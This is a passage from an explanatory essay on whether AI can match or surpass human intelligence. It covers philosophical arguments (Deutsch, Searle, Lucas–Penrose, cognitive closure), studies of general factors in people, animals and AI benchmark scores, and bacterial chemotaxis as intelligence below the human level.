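### What Deutsch would accept as AGI

Deutsch's parity between people and machines applies only to AGI, and he sets a high standard for what counts as AGI. He told Patel that no lesser system could have had the idea of the smartphone when most people thought it would fail. In an earlier essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argued that people should leave an AGI free to make its own conjectures.

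Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later proposed a test in which a future model, GPT-8, works out a theory of quantum gravity and can explain how it did so and why it picked that problem. The Decoder's *True general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing, because he thinks that human thought is mainly about choosing motivations. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture does not meet this standard, since the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed the problem. In July 2026 Deutsch spoke on the limitations of large language models in the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme.

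But choosing a problem is different from explaining something. A machine could produce better explanations than any scientist and still fail Deutsch's test because people had told it what to explain.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers disagreed in public about how much universality matters. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun denied on a podcast that general intelligence exists. In his view, the term just means human-level intelligence, and people are specialists. He said we are weak at chess because we cannot explore or remember enough possible moves.

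Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he called both human brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

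In their paper on specialised AI, Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues reply that people have neither general nor universal intelligence. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and argue that even if brains are, their finite resources limit us to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

People can learn only a tiny fraction of possible rules. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts has to cover 2⁶⁰ cases, so a person who could memorise 10¹⁵ answers would know less than a thousandth of one such rule. But nearly all of these rules, like the data sets that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over, have no pattern and so contain nothing to explain. Deutsch could therefore accept that people can learn only a tiny fraction of them and still hold his view.

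Hassabis and LeCun agree that brains are finite and that people can do a remarkable variety of things. They disagree about whether to describe a system by what it could do with unlimited resources. That description is too broad for comparing minds, because it also fits the universal machine with 22 instructions. Hassabis's claim is also about learning, and a machine that can run every program may have no way of finding the right one. Turing's results do not show that brains can find it, so Hassabis needs a further premise about how brains learn, much as Deutsch needs one about how people explain.

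### Minds that are closed to some truths

The opposite view is that human minds have a fixed structure that permanently prevents them from understanding some truths. The philosopher Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure in the 1989 paper "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?". A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so a monkey may understand things a rat cannot, and we may understand things a monkey cannot.

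McGinn applied the idea to consciousness. He argued that some natural property of the brain must produce it. But we know consciousness only by introspection and the brain only through the senses, and neither reveals both. Scientists could try to infer the property from what they observe, but McGinn thought that physical observations would lead them only to more physical concepts of the same sort. People would then be unable to understand the link, even if another kind of mind found it simple.

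The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar position from biology. He separates problems, which our minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. A rat can learn many mazes but not one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers, because it lacks the concept of a prime number. Chomsky sees no reason why people should be the only organism without such limits. Children learn language so quickly because the structure they inherit rules out most of the possibilities, and a mind without any such structure would learn nothing.

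These arguments give the kind of reason Deutsch demands, but he can dispute their premises. Popper's followers hold that concepts are guesses, which need not resemble anything in perception or introspection. Physicists, for example, arrived at curved spacetime although nobody had seen it. McGinn can reply that the physicists extended ordinary ideas of shape and distance, and that no such extension leads from neurons to experience. A possible objection to Chomsky's analogy is that a rat cannot explain anything, whereas a person who is bad at mazes can learn about primes, write down the rule and follow it.

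Neither side can produce a decisive example, because nobody could recognise a truth that is closed to everyone. Machines might provide indirect evidence. If an AI system used a theory to make reliable predictions, and experts still could not understand the theory after the system had spent decades explaining it, closure would become much more plausible. If people keep coming to understand what machines discover, Deutsch's view will gain support.

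## The view that intelligence is not computation

Deutsch accepts that the brain is a computer and that the right program would make another computer think. Many critics of AI reject this view. The argument they oppose has two premises. The first is that a computer can simulate any physical process closely enough, including those in the brain. The second is functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, regardless of what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with pain. In people, a certain kind of nerve activity may play the role of pain, but a Martian made of silicon would also be in pain if some state inside it played the same role. If intelligence also depends only on function, the brain is one of many ways to produce it.

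In *What Is Intelligence?*, the Google researcher Agüera y Arcas (2025) argues that intelligence is computation. He bases his argument on Turing's universal machine, which can reproduce the results of any other computer. Engineers rely on this whenever they move software to a new kind of chip. He concludes that if intelligence is a matter of function, "imitation is the real thing."

Agüera y Arcas also argues that life is a form of computation. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann reasoned that an organism that can copy itself must contain a tape of instructions and a device that follows them to assemble molecules, and that the tape must include the instructions for building the device. Biologists later found that DNA is the tape and that structures called ribosomes do the assembling. Living things can also perform one function in several ways. Cells make ATP, the molecule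 that carries their energy, by one process when they have enough oxygen and by another when they run short, and the body can use the ATP from either.

The ATP example also helps the other side. A muscle can use ATP however the cell made it, but simulated ATP would not move anything. The philosopher John Searle similarly remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to get us wet. A simulated calculator, however, gives real answers, because a sum is only information. A chess move, a proof or a diagnosis is also information, so a simulated thinker that produces one has really produced it. This does not settle whether the simulation understands what it has produced.

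### Symbols and understanding

Searle's main argument, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), concerns understanding. He considered a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat it, which is not stated in the story, because it had general information about restaurants. Searle objected to "strong AI," the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story, but not to using such programs as tools for studying the mind.

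Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shape and tell him which ones to hand out in response to the ones that come in. He does not know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the symbols he hands out are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese.

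In this example, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program. Since he understands nothing, running the program is not enough for understanding. The same is true of any other program, because a person could follow its rules in the same way. Brains do produce understanding, so they must do more than run a program, and an artificial mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's. Searle did not deny that a machine could think, because he regarded the brain as a machine.

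The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that he is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of person, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he would still not know that any of the symbols meant "hamburger". Defenders of this reply can say that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle rejected this because the second system would know only which squiggle follows which, but that assumes what he set out to prove. If the answers came from an accurate internal model of restaurants and customers, the experience of the person applying the rules would not settle whether having such a model amounts to understanding.

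The room is also hard to imagine accurately. If a program needed a trillion calculations for each word, a person who did one a second would take about 32,000 years to write one word. This slowness does not refute Searle's argument, which is about what is true in principle, but it is a reason to distrust our intuitions about the room.

Whether or not Searle's Chinese room argument is sound, it places no limit on what machines can do, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Legg and Hutter define intelligence only by success, so by their definition the room would be as intelligent as the speaker at this task.

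### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose claim that people can do something no computer can. They rely on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that in effect means "This sentence has no proof in the system." If the system could prove the sentence, it could also prove that such a proof exists, and so it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

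Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued from this that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine has a fixed set of operations and starting assumptions, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot prove the system's Gödel sentence.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
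4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the person's mind is not that machine.

If an engineer adds the missing sentence to the machine's assumptions, the result is a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a rule for adding such sentences forever has one it cannot prove. Lucas compared the debate to a game in which his opponent names any machine and he then finds something it cannot do.

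The weak point is the claim that a person can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's proof shows only that it is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they cannot prove theirs.

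Lucas replied that people make mistakes but are not fundamentally inconsistent. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so he thought an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people give up one of two conflicting statements when they notice the conflict. Language models are a counterexample, because they are machines that sometimes contradict themselves without going on to assert everything. People can also overlook errors for a long time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which nobody refuted until 1890.

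Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, is that people might be machines whose program is too complicated for them to construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might help to write the sentence down, but they still could not tell that it was true without knowing that the program was consistent. People also seem to have a limitation like the one Lucas found in machines. For example, Lucas cannot assert C. H. Whiteley's sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula" without contradicting himself, though other people can see that it is true.

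Penrose gave a new version of the argument in 1994. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning is exactly some formal system F, and the mathematician knows this reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood. Then F is sound, and so is a larger system that adds the statement "I am F". The mathematician can see that the larger system's Gödel sentence is true. But the larger system cannot prove it, although by assumption it captures everything the mathematician can work out. Penrose concluded that no formal system matches the mathematician's reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that claiming to know one's own soundness already leads to a contradiction by itself, so Penrose's contradiction does not show that the mathematician is not a machine.

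In 1951, Gödel drew the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, agrees that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is not a machine.

Even if Lucas were right, the limitation on machines would be small. He called the question they cannot answer "rather niggling" and accepted that a machine could be much better than a mind in nearly all respects. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades.

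### Relevance and living things

The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Our Frame Problem* illustrates the problem of relevance with a person who makes coffee without first ruling out the possibility that an evil genius has poisoned it. A robot that had to reject every such possibility by logic would never make the coffee.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm can solve the general problem of picking out what is relevant. They distinguish small worlds from large ones. A chess game is a small world because its pieces, moves and goal are all definite. Organisms live in a large world, where clues are scarce or misleading and there is no complete list of the things that might matter. An algorithm solves a problem by searching a set of possibilities, so something must first determine what belongs in the set. A second algorithm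 could do this only by searching its own set, which would require a third algorithm, and so on forever. Organisms do pick out what is relevant, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms do not do it by computation.

In their account, things matter to organisms because organisms can die. A cell continually makes its own parts, so staying alive is a goal that nobody gave it. Nutrients are good for it because they serve that goal, and toxins are bad because they threaten it. An algorithm's goals come from outside, even when its designers give it only a general target, such as completing sentences. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, lists seven features of general intelligence and argues that researchers can formalise only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity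 and finding new ways to represent what one knows.

The endless regress would defeat a program that started with nothing, but neither programs nor organisms do. Jaeger and colleagues themselves attribute a bacterium's responses largely to evolution, and training shapes which information a language model treats as relevant. Both are long processes of trial and selection that narrow down what to attend to before the individual meets a problem, so the regress stops there. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that evolution keeps creating possibilities that nobody could have listed in advance, while a simulation of it works within a fixed space. They accept that algorithms can imitate evolution and claim only that no algorithm can capture all of it. But they do not show how much an algorithm must miss, or whether what it misses would matter for any particular task.

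AI systems now handle many open-ended problems. A language model gives advice on making coffee without working through a list of people who might poison it. Language models also routinely explain puns, although Jaeger wrote in 2023 that a purely formal system contains no double meanings. The ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on them when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

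Critics reply that people determined what was relevant. Models learn from text in which people have recorded what matters to them, and developers choose what training rewards. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 decided which rules and goals systems had to discover. Jaeger and colleagues add that a program that can switch between several ways of framing a problem has one larger frame that somebody gave it. These are good reasons to doubt that models will cope with problems unlike any in their training. But children also learn from other people what matters. And if every success by a machine can be attributed to a larger frame, no achievement could count against the theory. The theory would then be about where abilities come from and would not predict what machines will fail to do.

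### Bodies and groups

Other critics think intelligence depends on having a body and belonging to a society. The Conversation published a version of this view in February 2026. It holds that infants learn through touch, movement and imitation, and that these experiences ground their later abstract thinking, whereas language models learn only statistical patterns in text. It also holds that human achievements are collective, because scientists depend on a shared language, institutions and the work of earlier generations. On this view, comparing an AI system with a single person is a category error.

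Brock agrees that the body contributes to intelligence but considers this contribution additional computation. For example, a springy leg can help control a robot's steps. Brock also points out that no intelligence is literally disembodied, since every computer is a physical object whose layout determines what it computes. A better objection to a model trained only on text is that it lacks experience, but developers can also train models on video and robot data.

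The social argument sets a higher standard for machines but does not show that they cannot meet it. Genewein and colleagues already compare superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working together. The Conversation's claim that AI systems do not cooperate is out of date, because developers now run teams of AI agents that divide up work. Agüera y Arcas also believes intelligence is social. He thinks several kinds of animals, including birds, whales and primates, evolved larger brains because life in large groups required them to model one another's minds. He regards this modeling as a kind of computation, and argues that AI models already do it when they work out what a user wants.

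### What would follow if the critics were right

Even if the critics are right that computation alone does not make a system intelligent, AI might far surpass people at any task where someone can check the result. A program can win at chess without understanding the game, and a new drug can cure patients even if its designer did not care about them.

Searle and Lucas could accept this. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks but calls superintelligence "an unrealistic myth," because he thinks algorithms will never set their own goals or cope with badly defined problems. If he is right, people would still have to decide which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. That would significantly limit what machines could do alone, but it would limit what people could do with them much less, since anyone who can state a goal and recognise success can use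 a machine that has no goals of its own.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion could also hold if intelligence is not computation. It requires machines that are better than people at designing machines, and engineers can test whether a new chip or program outperforms the old one.

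## Whether abilities rise together in people, animals and AI models

Some people treat intelligence as one quantity, while others deny that abilities have a single order. The dispute depends partly on whether individuals who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which researchers can check. If they do, one number can summarise many abilities, and the choice of weights for those abilities matters less.

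### People

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, explained this pattern. The table below shows invented but realistic correlations between four tests. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated.

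| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Memory | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Puzzles | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

A common factor is a weighted total of the test scores, with weights chosen to account for as much of the variation in scores as possible. In this table it accounts for about 55 per cent. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the share for k tests is (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k. The average correlation here is 0.4, which gives (1 + 3 × 0.4) ÷ 4, or 55 per cent. If the four tests were unrelated, no weighted total could account for more than 25 per cent.

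For real tests of people the figure is usually 40 to 60 per cent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The paper also reports that the general factors from different sets of tests, which psychologists designed independently, correlate at more than 0.95. Two psychologists who choose different tests will therefore rank most people in nearly the same order, so the choice of weights does not matter much, at least among people.

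These correlations do not show that a single ability causes them. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test samples many separate abilities, and that the samples overlap. If the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on 40 of them at random, two tests will share about 16, so their correlation will be about 16 ÷ 40, or 0.4. That matches the average in the table, even though nobody in this example has a general ability. Abilities may also help one another grow, as when reading enlarges a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from g as a single cause in the mind, which is still a theory.

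### Animals

Researchers look for a common factor in animals by giving many individuals of one species the same set of tasks. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes the usual criterion: one factor must load positively on every task and explain more than 30 per cent of the variation. The 30 per cent threshold is low when there are few tasks. With four, an average correlation of 0.07 between tasks would be enough to pass it.

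Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave a broad set of tasks to cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, because most earlier work had used rodents or compared whole groups of species (*General Intelligence in Another Primate*, 2009). *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed such work and concluded that recent studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence in mammals. It added that researchers still need to show that a statistical factor can be interpreted as general intelligence.

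Critics thought even this went too far. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait, so we cannot infer from it how minds evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and also raise concerns about ranking species. Thomson's example supports these critics because it produces a table of positive correlations without any general ability.

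Researchers also compare species to find out whether some kinds of animal are better than others at nearly everything. Earlier surveys of primates had reached conflicting conclusions. *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others* (Deaner, 2006) combined the results of many experiments. According to Discover's *What are the smartest primates*, Deaner sorted the experiments into nine types of task, such as finding a way through a maze, and ranked 24 groups of closely related species. Very few groups did well on one type and particularly badly on another. Great apes clustered at the top of the ranking and lemurs at the bottom.

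This is good evidence that primates have a rough order, and it partly answers Kevin Kelly's challenge to rank animals by intelligence. However, Deaner studied primates partly because most of them rely on vision and can handle objects, so the same procedures suit nearly all of them. An octopus or a bat would need different procedures, and a difference in scores might then reflect the procedures instead of the animals.

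A later paper by Deaner and colleagues, *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability* (2007), found that the primates' results followed total brain size more closely than brain size relative to the body. This pattern may not hold for other animals. In an account by Grand Valley State University, Deaner acknowledged that elephants and whales have larger brains than people, though it is hard to imagine they are smarter, and suggested that some correction for body size is probably necessary. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* objects more generally to the assumption that very different brains have evolved the same general capacities in different amounts.

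### AI models

Researchers look for a common factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, as the tests. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared 15 benchmarks. The median correlation between model rankings was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for two in different fields. Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding too.

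Several teams have measured how much of the variation in AI models' test scores a single factor explains. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that a general factor explained about 66 per cent, in a sample that Krakauer puts at 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 per cent, though up to three factors were larger than expected by chance. Krakauer's figure was 90 per cent, for 19 models on five benchmarks.

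AI models' raw scores show a stronger common factor than people's, but the factor is inflated because the models include old and new ones, and new ones are better at almost everything. Testing children aged five to eighteen together would also produce a very strong common factor, because older children do better on every test. Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting the score expected from each model's release date, which is like comparing children of the same age. The factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive, so time explains only part of the general factor.

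Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as laboratories have developed different specialities. On four benchmarks, its share was 92 per cent for models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 per cent for models since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But the second figure comes from only four models. Ceilings may also explain part of the fall, because once all the leading models score above 90 per cent on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly noise, which lowers the correlations.

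Another of Krakauer's arguments for specialisation is weaker. After the general factor was subtracted from the five-benchmark scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. The subtraction nearly guarantees this result. Because the factor weights the five tests almost equally, the remainders of a model's scores must add up to about zero, and five quantities that add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. The correlation was still 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and short programming tasks. This suggests that models differ in difficult reasoning and in routine execution as well as in overall ability.

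### Joining many tests into one scale

Benchmarks do not stay useful for long. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score about zero on a very hard mathematics test, and two strong recent models would both score nearly 100 per cent on an easy test of common sense, so neither test could show which model of the pair is better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, overcomes this by linking tests through models that have taken more than one. If models A and B have taken an easy test, and B and C a harder one, A and C can be compared through their results relative to B.

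The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50 per cent. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score σ(−1.6), or 17 per cent, and GPT-5 would score σ(2.6), or 93 per cent. Ho and colleagues found the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 known scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

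The single number fits the scores well, explaining 81 per cent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time that people need for the longest tasks a model can usually complete, a measure that was not used in the fit. In this relationship, the length of those tasks doubles with each rise of 0.19 in capability. Genewein and colleagues call stitching a sound framework for extrapolating AI capabilities.

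The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one easy benchmark at zero. Which steps on the scale count as equal also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. An online essay, *General capability*, objects that questions such as whether AI progress is speeding up need a scale with truly equal steps, while the available scores may show only which systems are more capable, not by how much. The link to task length gives the steps a practical meaning, but in units of human working time.

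The problem of weights also arises for AI models, because a model's position on the scale depends partly on which tests people have chosen to write. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although the questions would be the same. Their collection of benchmarks also leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Epoch AI keeps an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on 41 benchmarks. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it excels in its own field.

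### General ability or larger training runs

The common factor in AI models might reflect only their size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues. Their strongest factor, which they named comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models had more general ability, but with diminishing returns, and concluded that other characteristics must matter too. They doubted that the factor was intelligence and suggested calling it achievement, because the benchmarks mostly test what models have learned.

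Size and general ability could both be part of the explanation, though. A larger training run could improve one underlying ability that helps with everything, or it could improve many separate abilities at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the first possibility the "deep" world and the second the "contingent" world. In the contingent world, each ability needs its own work, and models improve at everything only because customers want everything and developers pay for it.

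Early language models fit the deep world, because they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks just by learning to predict ordinary web text. AlphaGo, which had a single skill, fits the contingent one. Epoch AI also found a second, much weaker dimension in the scores. Models at one end were good at carrying out long tasks with tools but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models, so the dimension was called Claudiness. Anthropic has concentrated on coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as only slight evidence for the contingent world, because the dimension was on the border of statistical significance.

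Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to check whether models with high general scores also do well on an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. If they do, the general factor extends beyond the tests that developers target. The result matters for anyone who expects AI to become superhuman at everything. If the factor is deep, general progress would bring new abilities without separate work on each one. If it is contingent on what developers choose to train, AI could still surpass people across the board, but somebody would have to find the data and computing power for each ability.

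### Jagged abilities

A strong common factor can coexist with very uneven abilities. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on one test and 6, 7 and 8 on another. The scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation, even though all three models do well on the first test and badly on the second. Factor analysis uses only the differences between models, so it doesn't show this unevenness. If people score 50 and 95 on the same tests, the models are jagged compared with people, meaning that they are better at the first test but far worse at the second, which people find easier.

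*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made them worse at others that looked similar. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes studies from 2024 and 2025 that gave AI systems tests modelled on psychologists' tests for people. The systems had strong knowledge but were severely weak in basic functions such as storing long-term memories. Systems with similar total scores can also have different weaknesses. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that Opus 4.7 settled on wrong theories of the benchmark's games, while GPT-5.5 formed no theory at all.

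A small experiment in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) offers a partial explanation for uneven abilities. A neural network received boards of records, each of which determined five sums. The right prediction about the next board depended on one of those sums and on what had happened on earlier boards. In learning to predict, the network learned the sums unevenly, which accounted for some but not all of its wrong predictions. The experiment suggests that a system can learn the steps towards a goal well enough for most cases and still fail on particular inputs. Nobody knows how much of the unevenness of large models arises this way.

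A striking claim of jaggedness in 2026 comes from *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), a paper in Nature Communications. Its test resembles Epoch AI's proposal, is based on Kolmogorov complexity and is meant to be free of human bias. Models are given 100 short strings of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduces each. For the string 0101010101, a correct answer that captures the pattern, such as "repeat 01 five times", can earn full marks. An answer that lists the positions of the ones earns at most a tenth of the marks, and one that copies the string earns at most a hundredth. Within each type, answers earn more if they are simpler relative to the string. A perfect test score is 1.

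| Model | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | All correct, by listing positions | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 81% correct, by listing positions | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | All correct, by copying | 0.007 |
| ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 | All wrong | 0 |

Some newer models therefore did worse than older ones, although they did better on ordinary benchmarks. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil attributes this to developers tuning their models to tests designed around people. If Zenil is right, the common factor covers only the kinds of test that developers care about.

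All the models scored below 0.05, which is too close to zero to support that conclusion. The apparent decline comes from models giving a wrong formula instead of listing or copying the string. Copying requires no insight, so a model that looked for a pattern and failed would score lower than one that only copied the string. Some of the strings were random, and for those a copy is close to the best possible answer. Only the researchers' own method scored perfectly, and it uses a precomputed table of short programs and, as Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge, excels by design. They tested no people in this experiment and did not necessarily expect people to do well.

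The models in the table are also out of date, since the newest are from late 2025. By June 2026, ProPakistani reported, Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's index with 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. The leaders had therefore gained about half as much over GPT-5 as GPT-5 had gained over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since. We don't know whether they would do better, but a score of zero for their predecessors is poor evidence about them.

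### Comparing people and machines

People and AI models differ much more from each other than either group varies within itself. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried to put both on one scale, with nine levels of human test-taker from an average person to a committee of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and not much better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the reverse pattern. No single index can reproduce both patterns, so the lab could fit one only after leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

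It then modelled every test-taker as having four abilities instead of one: solving unfamiliar puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering older kinds of question. This version predicted held-out scores much better. In August 2026, the best models were above every human level on science. On puzzles they were still below the experts but had probably passed the average person, as they did in six of the ten runs of the analysis. Models have improved on such puzzles since then. The lab had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks. To get a stable answer, it had to make assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a less skilled person at everything.

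The science result also shows how a test can measure different things in people and machines. The lab's skilled generalists scored 22 per cent on a set of difficult four-option questions, where guessing would give 25, and experts scored 81 per cent on questions in their own fields. The best model scored 95 per cent. A person who scored that high would almost certainly be able to do scientific research, but the lab thinks the model's lead reflects broad recall more than research ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues more generally that checking a test on people does not show that it measures the same property in a machine.

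*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* measures how capable each individual is and how widely that capability extends. Unlike a common factor, which exists only within a group, these measures don't depend on a population, so they apply to people, animals and AI systems. The measures still require someone to choose the range of problems.

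A single scale of ability is therefore more trustworthy when the individuals on it are more alike. Among people, and among general-purpose language models of a similar age, it ranks individuals well unless they are close together, and it predicts results on familiar kinds of test. Among primates it gives a rough order. When people are compared with machines, a single score depends mostly on the mix of tests, so it is safer to compare them ability by ability. This can still give a clear overall result if a machine is better than people at every ability.

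## What lies below the human level

Intelligence below the human level is easier to study than intelligence above it because there are living examples. Even a bacterium is an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense, and it does better in some environments than in others.

### Organisms without neurons

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by chemotaxis, or movement in response to the concentration of a chemical. It swims in a nearly straight line, called a run, then tumbles and sets off in a new, largely random direction. When no food guides the cell, runs last about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*.

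*Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) explains why the cell needs a memory. The cell is so small that jostling water turns it round before it can reliably measure the difference in food concentration between its two ends. Instead, it compares the current concentration with that of a moment ago. If the concentration is rising, the cell extends its run, and if not, it tumbles sooner. It therefore spends more time swimming towards food than away from it, without ever working out where the food is.

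Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, found that this memory covers the past four seconds. The cell responds to the difference between the concentration in the latest second and the average over the three seconds before it. If the concentration was 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 in the three earlier seconds and 10.3 in the latest, the earlier average is 10.1, so the difference is +0.2 and the cell keeps going. In a steady concentration the difference is zero, whether the level is 10 or 1,000. Segall and colleagues also tested mutants that could not attach or remove chemical tags called methyl groups. These mutants responded to the latest second but did not compare it with earlier ones, so the memory seems to depend on the tags.

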